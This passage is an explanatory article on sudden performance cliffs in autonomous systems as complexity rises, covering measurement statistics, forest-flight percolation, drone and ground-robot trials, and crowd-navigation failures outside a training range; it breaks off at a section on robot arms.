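# Sharp performance cliffs as environments grow more complex, and how to find them before deployment

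## What a performance cliff is and how it is measured

A performance cliff is a large fall in a system's success rate over a small rise in the complexity of its environment. The term applies to any machine or program that has to complete a task without help, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a language agent (a program that lets a language model choose actions and carry them out with software tools). A system that looks dependable just before the cliff fails almost every time slightly beyond it. The opposite pattern is graceful degradation, a decline spread over a wide enough range of conditions that early losses are a warning of later ones.

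Engineers in other fields worried about cliffs long before anyone built language agents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety and security glossary defines a "cliff edge effect" as severely abnormal conditions that follow when a small deviation in one parameter abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) takes its vocabulary from materials science, where a brittle material snaps without first bending as a ductile one would. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off in performance once events push a system past its boundaries. Woods's warning that people easily become overconfident about where those boundaries lie applies to all testing.

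Language agents supply examples of both shapes. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) is a set of office tasks such as handling email and customer service. On it, the average score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 82.3 on tasks that needed one turn of interaction to 51.2 on tasks that needed seven. That is about five points per extra turn, and the score went down the whole way, so a tester who stopped at four turns would still have noticed the trend. Compare the puzzles in Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, had to move objects between rooms and containers while keeping track of where everything was. With 5 things to track it solved every puzzle. With 20 or more it solved none, and a finer scan put the fall near 14. (The first result is an average score and the second a success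 rate, so the two are comparable in shape only.)

### The response curve

Both results are points on a response curve, which plots the success rate against the complexity level. The complexity level is the value of the variable the tester increases. Each point summarises multiple runs, where a run is one attempt from start to success or failure.

Testers increase several kinds of complexity. Density is how crowded the space is, such as the number of obstacles per square metre. Novelty is how far conditions lie from those a learned system met during training. It has no natural unit, so performance is hard to plot against it. Horizon is the number of dependent steps that must all go right. State is the number of facts the system must track at once. Increasing one of these often increases another. For example, a bigger puzzle usually takes more moves. Song and Cai guarded against this in their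 main experiment by holding the horizon setting at 40 while they varied the state.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls this curve the "agent-characteristic curve" and defines its "spread" as the dispersion of success over difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored test questions on 18 scales of demand and drew curves for 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

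That even-chance level is one of two numbers in the logistic curve, the usual formula for a success rate that starts near 1 and ends near 0:

p(c) = 1 / (1 + exp((c − c50) / w))

Here c is the complexity level and p(c) is the success rate. When c equals c50, the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the success rate is one half. The parameter c50 therefore gives the location of the fall, and w gives its width. The success rate drops from 90% to 10% over about 4.4 × w levels, and at the steepest point it falls by 25/w percentage points per level.

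Take two systems that both have c50 = 20, one with w = 1 and the other with w = 5.

| Complexity level | Steep system (w = 1) | Gradual system (w = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 99.9% | 88% |
| 15 | 99% | 73% |
| 17 | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 23 | 5% | 35% |
| 25 | under 1% | 27% |
| 30 | under 0.1% | 12% |

As complexity rises from level 17 to level 23, the steep system goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure, while the gradual system's success rate falls by 30 percentage points.

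Now suppose a buyer tests each system 100 times at level 10. The steep one will most likely have no failures and the gradual one about twelve, so the buyer picks the steep one. That is the right choice if conditions in use never go past level 15, because the steep system is better everywhere below 20. It is risky if nobody can guarantee how high the level will go. The steep system's clean record also gives no one a reason to investigate further, as twelve failures would.

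Bush and colleagues sketched this pair of curves in the 1990s, showing that the brittle system performs better within its tolerances but degrades faster outside them. They also noted that designers produce brittle systems by choosing the settings that perform best in normal operation and rarely examining what those settings do outside it.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) gives an example of easy tests hiding a fall in performance. Agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each hop to find the next one. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded 100% of the time on chains of 2 and 4 hops, so a benchmark that stopped at 4 would have missed its fall to 87% at 8 hops and 13% at 16.

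### Steepness depends on the axis

Mittal doubled the number of hops each time, so the drop from 87% at 8 hops to 13% at 16 takes up a single step on a chart that spaces doublings evenly. The drop averages about nine percentage points for each of the eight added hops, but Mittal tested nothing between 8 and 16, so the loss may be uneven.

The same thing happens with any doubling scale. If a robot succeeds 90% of the time among 100 obstacles and 10% of the time among 200, its success rate falls by 80 percentage points over one doubling, but by an average of only 0.8 points per added obstacle.

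METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses this axis for its best-known measurements. It ranks tasks by the time t that a human expert needs, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of that time. In the notation above, c is log t, c50 is the logarithm of the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and equal distances along the axis represent equal multiples of task length. In March 2026 the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80% at a little over one hour and 50% at about twelve. Plotted in hours, the curve drops 20 percentage points in roughly the first hour and another 30 over almost eleven more hours, whereas plotted in doublings it is a smooth S that is steepest at about twelve hours.

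When two groups disagree about whether AI systems fail abruptly, it helps to check which units they are using. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on how well language models did text-based job tasks. It measured slopes in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which falls in a straight line when the response curve is logistic. In these data, a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. Starting from a 60% success rate, that is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points. For METR's earlier data on software and research tasks, the paper found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep, and classed that result with the "crashing waves" of its title.

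Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for this large difference. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed the slope, and errors in the estimated task lengths would have to be implausibly large to close the gap. They think the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks are relatively deterministic (find this bug, implement that algorithm) and many office tasks have no single right answer. But even a slope of 1.08 is hard to call a cliff, because task length would have to increase something like ten-thousandfold for success to fall from 90% to 10%.

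The right axis depends on how conditions change where the system will work. If a station concourse can go from 100 people to 200 between trains, a doubling is a small step, and a drop in performance within one doubling is a cliff for any robot crossing the concourse. If a warehouse owner adds shelves one at a time over a year, the same curve leaves plenty of time to react.

### Steep curves, jumps and averages

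A logistic curve is continuous even when w is tiny. At a true discontinuity, success would jump from one value to another with nothing in between, and no finite set of tests can establish that. Testers can only show that the fall happens somewhere between two neighbouring levels. Song and Cai use "phase transition", the physicist's term for changes such as water boiling, to mean a sharp change across the grid of levels they tested, and they do not claim to have found a mathematical discontinuity. The distinction hardly matters for anyone deciding whether to deploy a system. The useful comparison is between the width of the fall and the ordinary day-to-day variation in conditions. If the level routinely varies by three either way around 20, a fall with w = 1 is as bad as a jump.

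Some reports of sudden collapse also describe partial failures that appear before it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning models whose performance is fairly stable at low complexity and then drops rapidly past a threshold specific to each task. Between those two stages, partial failures were common. Models stated the rules of a puzzle correctly and then broke them, or stopped too early. A tester who read the transcripts might have predicted the drop.

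Other reports measure too few difficulty levels to show a cliff. *REASONING GYM* (2025) uses "difficulty cliff" for the difference between an easy and a hard setting of the same tasks, where OpenAI's o3-mini lost 71.9% on code. But a steady decline and a sudden drop can produce the same two scores, so telling them apart requires testing levels in between. *Modeling Failure Dynamics in Time-Constrained Authentication Systems* (2026), which studies menu-based logins that time out, is stricter. It counts a "success cliff" only where the drop from one level to the next is large and clearly larger than the drop before it, so a steady decline doesn't qualify, however large the total loss. Formal statistical tests for a cliff build on the same comparison of neighbouring levels. Scoring can also make a drop steeper, when a task with many parts counts as failed after one mistake.

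Averages can also make sharp falls look gentle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent had an even chance of success on tasks that take an expert around 2 hours 17 minutes, but its results varied widely from task to task. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If twenty task types each had a cliff at a different level between 10 and 30, the pooled curve would slope gently downward, but a user who only ever did one of those tasks would still meet a cliff. Pooling different models could have the same effect, so Mertens and colleagues also fitted each of their models separately. With few exceptions, the separate curves were no steeper than the pooled one.

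The fitted width, w, is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Language models occasionally fail these tasks, but a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so the failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the estimated 50% point from twelve hours to nine and almost doubled the 80% point to over two hours. Occasional failures on easy tasks can therefore make a cliff look like a gradual decline, so measured success rates near the fall are more reliable than a w fitted to the whole range.

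### How many runs a success rate needs

Every point on a response curve is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and it needs an interval around it. The textbook interval for an observed success rate p in n runs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It breaks down just where cliffs make it matter. If all n runs succeed, the square root is zero and the interval has no width at all, as though ten successes proved perfection. Mittal used the Wilson score interval instead, which behaves properly near 0 and 1. For 95% confidence, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

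(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The success rates that Mittal reports for the hidden-chain task are all multiples of one fifteenth, to two decimals, which suggests 15 runs per point. If so, Qwen2.5-72B's score of 87% at 8 hops has a confidence interval from 62% to 96%, and its score of 13% at 16 hops has one from 4% to 38%. These intervals do not overlap, so the fall is real even with so few runs. The interval for the perfect score at 4 hops extends down to 80%, so the true success rate there could be well below 100%. With 100 runs per point, the number Song and Cai used in their main grid, the lower limit for a perfect score rises to 96%. A score of 50% still has an interval from 40% to 60%, so estimates are least precise in the middle of the fall, where testers most need precision.

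If a system has not failed in any of n test runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, repeats this rule, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives q ≈ 3/n for small q, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

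Fifteen runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 20% (the exact figure is 18%), and a hundred are consistent with a rate of up to 3%. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, all at the complexity level in question. The steep system in the table could pass 3,000 runs at level 10 and still fail half the time at level 20.

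The rule also requires the runs to be independent, which repeated attempts at the same task are not. An agent that fails a puzzle once tends to fail it again, so ten attempts at each of ten puzzles give less information than one attempt at each of a hundred. METR allows for this by resampling first families of similar tasks, then tasks within a family, then single attempts. The resulting intervals for the task length an agent can handle are wide, often a factor of two in either direction.

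## Obstacle density in robot navigation: when safe paths run out

A robot crossing a cluttered space needs only one safe route. As obstacles fill the space, it can lose most of its routes and still get through, until the last one is gone. This has been proved to happen at a single sharp threshold in one idealised case. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, asked how fast a bird could fly through an endless random forest without ever hitting a tree.

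### The critical-speed theorem

The forest is a flat plane with circular trees on it. In the simplest version, called a Poisson forest, the trees stand at random, independently of each other, with an average of ρ trees per unit of area. A patch of area A then contains no tree centre with probability exp(−ρA). For example, at an average of one tree per 25 m², a 25 m² patch contains no tree centre 37% of the time.

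The bird always flies forward at a constant speed ν. It can also move left or right at any speed up to 1, so ν is the ratio of its forward speed to its maximum sideways speed. Every position it can reach lies within a cone ahead of it with an opening angle of α = 2 arctan(1/ν). This angle is 90° at ν = 1, about 11° at ν = 10 and under 4° at ν = 30. The bird has a perfect map of every tree, so poor sensing cannot cause a crash.

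The proof uses two facts. First, whether an endless safe path exists does not depend on where the forest sits, because shifting the whole forest ten metres to the left would shift any such path with it. In an "ergodic" forest, which roughly means one where far-apart regions are almost independent of each other, a property like that has a probability of either 0 or 1. Second, the bird can follow any path at a lower speed, so slowing down never removes a path.

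The probability that an endless safe path exists is always 0 or 1, and it never rises as speed increases. It can therefore change at most once, dropping from 1 below a critical speed to 0 above it. Above the critical speed, no planning algorithm can keep the robot safe indefinitely, because no endless safe path exists.

This argument shows that a threshold exists but not where it is. To locate it, Karaman and Frazzoli used percolation theory, the mathematics of when random local openings join into an endless route. The textbook case is a square grid in which each link is open with probability p. Every connected group of open links is finite when p is below one half, but an infinite group exists with certainty when p is above it. Raising p from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore creates an infinite connected group, even though it barely changes the chance that any given link is open.

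For the forest, they divided the plane ahead of the bird into triangular cells that match its zigzags, and counted a cell as open if it contains no tree centre. With trees of radius r, a cell is open with probability exp(−2ρr²/sin α). Writing sin α in terms of the speed ν gives exp(−ρr²(ν + 1/ν)), which is close to exp(−ρr²ν) for a fast bird. At high speed, doubling the tree density ρ therefore lowers this probability about as much as doubling the speed. An endless chain of open cells exists whenever the probability is above a threshold, which is at most 0.866 for this pattern of cells. With trees of radius 1 and one tree per 100 square units, a path is therefore guaranteed for any ν up to about 14.

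The argument that paths run out at high speed starts with the region in front of each tree from which the bird can no longer miss it. This "shadow" is about ten tree radii long at ν = 10 and grows with speed. Where two shadows overlap, they create another region from which the bird could dodge either tree but not both, even if the gap between the trunks is wide enough to fly through. Once the shadows join up across the plane, the bird will hit a tree whichever route it takes.

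The two bounds leave a range of speeds undecided, so Karaman and Frazzoli simulated that range, using 200 forests of about 50,000 trees each for every combination of density and speed. Near the critical speed, the largest connected shadow widened rapidly, and it widened even more rapidly in larger forests.

### Short flights, mixed forests and limited sight

The chance of survival jumps from 1 to 0 only for endless flight. For a fast enough bird, Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the chance of surviving for a time T is at most c₁ × exp(−c₂T), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This chance shrinks exponentially with time but is not zero, so a short flight well above the critical speed can succeed. If the chance of survival halved with every 100 m, 71% of 50 m flights would succeed, but only 3% of 500 m flights would. A tester who flies 50 m at a time could easily approve a speed that would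 almost always fail on a 500 m mission.

Below the critical speed, a safe path exists somewhere in the forest, but it may not start where the robot is.

The theorem also requires the forest to be ergodic, and the paper gives a counterexample for when it is not. Suppose a biased coin toss determines whether the whole forest is sparse or dense, and the bird flies at a speed that is safe in the sparse forest but fatal in the dense one. The probability of an endless path is then the probability that the forest is sparse, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Pooling results from sites of different density gives a similarly intermediate figure, and can hide cliffs just as pooling different tasks does.

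The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the robot has a perfect map. A real robot sees only nearby trees, and Karaman and Frazzoli note that it may be unable to find a path even when one exists. The critical speed is therefore an upper limit, and real systems can fail well below it.

Real robots can slow down, though. For a robot that can stop and turn anywhere, the problem becomes ordinary disc percolation, which means finding the density at which obstacles, each enlarged by the robot's radius, block all long routes. Karaman and Frazzoli cite estimates that put this threshold at about 4.51 overlapping neighbours per disc. If the discs are randomly scattered, they then cover 68% of the ground, far more clutter than most robots ever meet. If a slow robot fails in a much emptier space, a shortage of routes is probably not the reason.

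### Drones in simulated and real forests

*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) tested drones in the same kind of random forest. The simulated forest measured 30 by 60 m, with trees about 0.6 m thick, and the drone had to fly 40 m without crashing. The paper compared two conventional planners with a neural network. One planner built a map from several camera images and planned a route through it. The other picked from a fixed set of manoeuvres in reaction to the latest image. The network had learned in simulation by imitating an expert planner with full knowledge of the obstacles.

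Each system was tested in ten random forests at each of three densities (one tree per 49, 36 and 25 m²). At 3 m/s all three systems completed every run, even in the densest forests. At 10 m/s the two conventional planners completed none, even in the sparsest, so density made no difference to them at either speed. The network completed 90% of its runs at 10 m/s in the sparsest forests and 60% in the densest. With ten runs at each density, the 95% intervals are 60% to 98% and 31% to 83%, so the difference could be chance.

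A simpler experiment helps to explain why. Loquercio and colleagues flew the simulated drone straight at a pole 6 m away, at speeds from 3 to 13 m/s. The top speed for avoiding an obstacle like this depends on how far ahead the drone sees and how long it takes to react. In its simplest form the limit is

v = s / (t_react + t_dodge)

where s is the distance at which the drone notices the obstacle, t_react is the delay before it acts and t_dodge is the time it needs to move aside. With s = 6 m, a reaction time of 0.1 s and a dodge of 0.5 s, the limit is 10 m/s. If branches hide the obstacle until it is 3 m away, the limit falls to 5 m/s. Density can therefore cause crashes by shortening the view, long before the routes run out.

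The map-building planner took 65 milliseconds to process each image, compared with 10 for the network on the same processor. With perfect depth measurements, the planner completed every run at speeds up to 5 m/s. With the noisy depth that stereo cameras produce, it needed two or three images to confirm that the pole was there, and it hit a cliff, failing every run at 5 m/s and above. The network degraded gracefully on the same task, losing only ten percentage points to the noise at 10 m/s and nothing at lower speeds.

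The network's success rate also declined gradually with speed in real forests and snowy mountain terrain. It never crashed at 3 or 5 m/s, and it succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and 60% at 10 m/s. In simulation at 10 m/s, even the expert planner, which was given every obstacle's position, often failed to find a safe trajectory. The theorem seems to explain this, but the expert searches by random sampling, so it may have missed existing safe trajectories.

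More recent flights separate density from speed more clearly. Karhunen, Hakala and colleagues (2025), in *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*, flew a small drone through two spruce plots in Helsinki, one with about 1,040 trees per hectare and the other with about 2,220. The drone detected obstacles only with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. They made 15 flights at each speed in each plot, each covering about 60 m in a straight line. The table gives the results for the software they had improved after a first round of tests.

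| Trees per hectare | Target speed | Density × speed | Successes | Failures from leaf clouds | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | 1 m/s | 1,040 | 12/15 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,040 | 2 m/s | 2,080 | 12/15 | 2 | 1 |
| 2,220 | 1 m/s | 2,220 | 15/15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,220 | 2 m/s | 4,440 | 5/15 | 5 | 5 |

(The paper's abstract credits the faster flights in the sparser forest with 15/15, which contradicts its own results table and its account of the individual flights.)

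Doubling the density at 1 m/s did not lower the success rate, and doubling the speed in the sparser forest barely lowered it. Doubling both cut it to a third. This roughly fits the theorem, since a fast bird's success depends on the product of density and speed. The success rate was high in the two middle rows, where the products are nearly equal, and low in the last row, where the product is twice as large. No test covered products between 2,220 and 4,440, so how the success rate falls across that range is unknown.

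Leaves complicate the comparison. The propellers blew them off the ground, the lidar registered them as obstacles, and the software then classified the drone's position as inside an obstacle. The leaves were dry and rose often during the fast flights in the dense forest, but they were moist and rose only occasionally during the slow ones. If every flight that failed because of leaves is excluded, the success rate at 2 m/s still drops from 12 of 13 in the sparser forest to 5 of 10 in the denser one. So density probably mattered at 2 m/s, but some of the difference between 15/15 and 5/15 came from the weather.

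Safe routes almost certainly remained in the denser plot. If a typical trunk has a radius of 10 cm, the trunks and the 40 cm that the planner kept clear around them cover only about 16% of the ground. Low branches were plentiful and must have blocked more than that, but all 15 slow flights found a way to the goal area. Karhunen and colleagues counted ten of those flights as successful because the drone got close and correctly gave up on a goal it couldn't reach. They blame the failures at 2 m/s on leaves, unstable flight and obstacles that came into view too late.

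The original software is an even clearer example of how a planning fault can look like a limit on density. At 1 m/s, it succeeded in 10 of 15 flights in the sparser forest and 6 of 15 in the denser one. Each time it replanned, it searched for the shortest route to the goal, and among dense trees that route kept switching from one side to the other. In one flight, the drone kept changing direction within a group of trees for about six minutes. Four of the nine failures in the denser forest happened instead because an invalid number in the planner's calculations shut off the motors. Karhunen and colleagues made the planner favour its previous route and had the drone stop whenever the invalid number appeared. With these and a few smaller changes, the drone succeeded in all 15 flights in the same dense forest.

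That original software came from another group, which had flown about 60 m with it at a target speed of 6 m/s in what looks like a sparse forest. In the Helsinki plot with 1,040 trees per hectare, it failed all three flights at 2 m/s before covering 20 m. The drones were different, so density may not fully explain the failures, but a buyer who relied on the published demonstration would not have expected them. Most of the literature is no more helpful. Of the ten earlier studies with real forest flights that Karhunen and colleagues reviewed, only four gave a numerical density and only four reported a success rate.

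### Tight courses in the BARN Challenge

Wheeled robots face a similar problem in the BARN (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) Challenge, a contest at the robotics conference ICRA. Every team programs the same small robot, which has a 2D laser scanner and a top speed of 2 m/s. Teams first compete in simulation, and the best go on to the conference, where the organisers build three courses out of cardboard boxes. The route through each course is obvious but leaves only a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. Each team gets five timed attempts per course.

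Xiao, Xu and colleagues report the 2024 results in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) and the 2023 results in an earlier paper with the same title (2023). The table shows all four finalists from 2024 and the top two of the six from 2023.

| Year | Team | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | LiCS-KI (winner) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| 2024 | MLDA_EEE | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
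| 2024 | AIMS | 2/5 | 0/5 | 3/5 |
| 2024 | EIT-NUS | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| 2023 | KUL+FM (winner) | 4/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| 2023 | INVENTEC | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 |

The 2024 winner went from ten successes in ten attempts to none in five. The drop is real even with so few attempts, because the 95% intervals don't overlap. The interval for ten out of ten starts at 72%, and the one for none out of five ends at 43%. It is unclear whether the drop is a cliff, because the third course was the longest as well as the hardest, and there is no measured scale for comparing the three. The third could have been slightly tighter than the second or much tighter.

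The AIMS results don't fit a single scale of difficulty. The robot was slow, and it finished the hardest course three times but never finished course 2. The organisers suspect a software bug. If they are right, the failures on course 2 had nothing to do with how cramped it was.

The winner's simulated results showed no sign of its collapse. Its score was 0.4762, and because a run can earn at most 0.5 and a failed run earns nothing, it must have succeeded in at least 95% of its simulated runs. Results were worse in the first contest, where the best systems from the simulated round could not complete a single attempt on the real courses (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The organisers had to change the rules and give every team 30 minutes of tuning per course. After tuning, the team that had come first in simulation came last of three, with two successes in nine counted attempts.

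Teams still had 20 minutes per course in 2024, so the table shows how these systems performed after experts had tuned them to the exact layout. A warehouse operator can't retune a robot every time a pallet moves. For 2025 the organisers planned to add moving obstacles and "cold trials", in which the robot runs each course before anyone tunes it. Cold trials would give buyers much more relevant results.

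### When more obstacles do not mean more failures

Success does not always fall as density rises. In Helsinki, the slow flights succeeded 12 out of 15 times in the sparser forest and 15 out of 15 times in the denser one. Leaf clouds caused all three failures, so this result is not evidence that higher density makes flight safer. But testing only in the denser forest, on the reasonable assumption that the hardest site covers the easier ones, would have missed the problem with leaves.

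Loquercio and colleagues found no effect of density at 3 m/s for any of their three systems, but their densest forest had 400 trees per hectare, less than a fifth as many as the harder Helsinki plot. A flat response curve shows only that density doesn't matter within the range and at the speed tested. In Helsinki, the same trees affected performance at 2 m/s but not at 1 m/s, so a tester who varies one factor at a time can miss the combination that causes failure.

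### Crowds and the freezing robot problem

People are harder to plan around than trees because they move, and a robot has to guess where they will go. A cautious planner keeps the robot out of any area a person might enter in the next few seconds. In a dense crowd these areas merge, the planner rejects every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary movements. Trautman and Krause named this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

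To apply the disc calculation to a crowd, suppose that people stand scattered at random, and that the robot and each person are circles with a radius of 0.3 m. If the planner adds no safety margin, the robot's centre must stay 0.6 m from the centre of each person, and long routes run out at about one person per square metre. With a margin of half a metre the limit drops to 0.3 people per square metre, and with a full metre it drops to 0.14. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the total distance between centres, so a small increase in the margin can greatly reduce the crowd density the robot can cross. Real crowds move and form lanes, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

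Trautman and Krause argued that shrinking the margins by predicting people's movements more accurately doesn't solve the problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence, a dense crowd might leave no gap. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed can't count on that. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner could include routes that open up as people step aside.

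A later planner, presented in *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme, 2023), takes up the idea by simulating how each moving obstacle will respond to the robot's actions. In a comparison over 4,500 random simulated cases, its success rate was up to 3.8 times that of an established planner. But to keep the computation manageable, it ignores how the moving obstacles respond to each other. Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme say this approximation is accurate when the obstacles are far apart and inaccurate when they are close together. It is therefore weakest in dense crowds, where freezing is also most likely.

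The opposite error, expecting people to step aside, is also dangerous. A planner that does this will do well in a simulation where people always move, but may run into someone who is looking at a phone. Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis (2024), in *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios*, point out that many simulated crowds consist of overly submissive people. In such crowds, a "blind" robot that drives straight ahead can beat the most advanced planners.

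They ran a broader test themselves, in which a simulated robot had to cross a space using each of eight navigation methods. They tested seven crowd densities, from 0.05 to 0.35 people per square metre, with 500 scenarios for each condition. In separate experiments they varied the width of the space, the directions in which people walked and the mix of behaviours, which included people who stood still or ignored the robot. Poor performance correlated most strongly with high density and narrow spaces, and less with walking directions and the mix of behaviours. These correlations don't show how suddenly performance falls as density rises. One method, a learned planner, learned to avoid collisions only when it trained among five people, so part of its trouble in larger crowds may come from its training range.

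Stratton and colleagues also tabulated how 40 earlier papers evaluated their robots. Half the evaluations used fewer than 0.1 people per square metre, and only four went above 0.25. If a crowd robot has a cliff at 0.3, most published evaluations would not have come close to it.

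## Conditions outside the training range

A robot that learned to cross crowds of at most 16 people can fail badly in a crowd of 17, even though that crowd is only slightly harder to cross than one of 15. A learned system is a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error. Training corrects its mistakes only under the conditions it encountered, which are its training range. Outside that range, the network still produces an answer, but without any check that the answer makes sense.

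### A crowd robot that fails at 17 people

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot to cross a 3 m by 3 m arena among 11 to 16 pedestrians. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. They then tested it with up to 21 pedestrians, using 500 runs for each number of pedestrians. A run counted as a safe success only if the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

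A simple network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of people varies. The usual solution is a row of slots, each holding one person's position and velocity relative to the robot, ordered from nearest to farthest. There are more slots than people, so the software fills the empty ones with padding, a constant that stands for someone very far away.

A normaliser then rescales every input to a similar size:

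x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the raw input, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that input during training. This works well for a slot that held many different people. But slot 17 held only padding throughout training, so its mean is the padding value and its standard deviation is zero. Normalisers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. If the padding is 10 m and the constant brings σ to 0.0001, a 17th person 2 m away produces an input of −80,000, while most inputs lie between −3 and 3. Many normalisers clip such values, perhaps to −10, but that is still extreme. The network also could not learn what slot 17 means, because that input never changed during training.

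Zhang and colleagues prevented this by capping how many neighbours the software encodes. Slots beyond the cap hold padding whatever the crowd size, so the network never receives an input there that was absent from training. The robot loses the exact positions of the people furthest away but still gets a few summary numbers about the whole crowd, such as its size. These numbers also go slightly beyond their training values when a 17th person arrives, but they varied during training, so the normaliser has a sensible scale for them.

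To test the cap and the sorting by distance separately, they ran all four combinations. The table gives safe success in per cent.

| Encoding | 11 people | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, sorted | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| No cap, sorted | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Cap, unsorted | 39.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| No cap, unsorted | 39.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

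Between 15 and 17 people, the sorted version without a cap lost 69 percentage points, while the capped version lost less than one. The crowd was the same, so the encoding caused the cliff. No test within the training range could have revealed it, because the two versions scored identically up to 15 people. That exact match suggests that the cap was 16. If so, the two versions were probably the same trained networks, differing only in whether the software passed on the 17th person's position.

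The uncapped networks also varied widely between random seeds at 17 people, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points. Such a spread can be a warning sign.

Without sorting, the robot did badly even in the smallest crowd, because a slot no longer had a consistent meaning. Zhang and colleagues also removed the reward they had added for keeping a distance from people, while keeping the capped encoding. Safe success with 21 people fell from 86.4% to 79.6%, so the reward helped, but far less than the cap did.

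### How much harder the crowd itself becomes

Some of the decline in larger crowds has nothing to do with training. ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance) is an analytical planner, which calculates a safe velocity from geometry and requires no training. Zhang and colleagues ran it in the same arena, along with three other learned policies trained on the same crowds.

| Method | 11 people | 15 | 17 | 21 |
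|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped policy | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 9.8 |

ORCA lost five points between 15 and 17 people and another 13 by 21, partly because it increasingly froze. It did so even with the unfair advantage of getting everyone's exact position and velocity from the simulator. So larger crowds make the task harder, but gradually.

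LSTM-RL, a network with memory, used the same capped encoding without the extra reward. It also declined gradually, which is further evidence that the encoding prevents the cliff. SARL and DS-RNN can take in any number of people without slots, so they have no padding that could cause errors, and they show no sudden drop. But they succeeded less than half the time even in the smallest crowd, so their gradual decline is not a reason to choose them.

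These results come from simulation, where pedestrians follow programmed rules, and the densest test crowd was only 31% denser than the densest in training. The capped policy lost 7.2 points between 19 and 21 people, more than it had lost between 11 and 19. It may have its own cliff in larger crowds, which nobody has tested.

Performance can decline outside the training range without collapsing. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) trained two policies among five simulated pedestrians and tested them among twenty in a larger space. Success fell from 92.9% to 68.0% for one policy and from 97.0% to 70.5% for the other, while ORCA's success fell from 95.7% to 74.4%. Both trained policies use attention, which weighs each neighbour's importance and accepts any number of neighbours. Results at two crowd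 sizes can't show the shape of the decline.

Training among twenty people raised the two policies to 87.0% and 90.2% in the larger crowd. Most of the loss therefore came from training in the smaller crowd, and only a small part from the difficulty of the larger one. The policies trained among twenty people also did slightly better among five people than those trained among five.

### Robot arms and moved cameras

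Most new conditions, such as a different lamp or a camera in a new place, can't be expressed as a number the way crowd size can, so researchers who study robot arms change one feature of a familiar task at a time.

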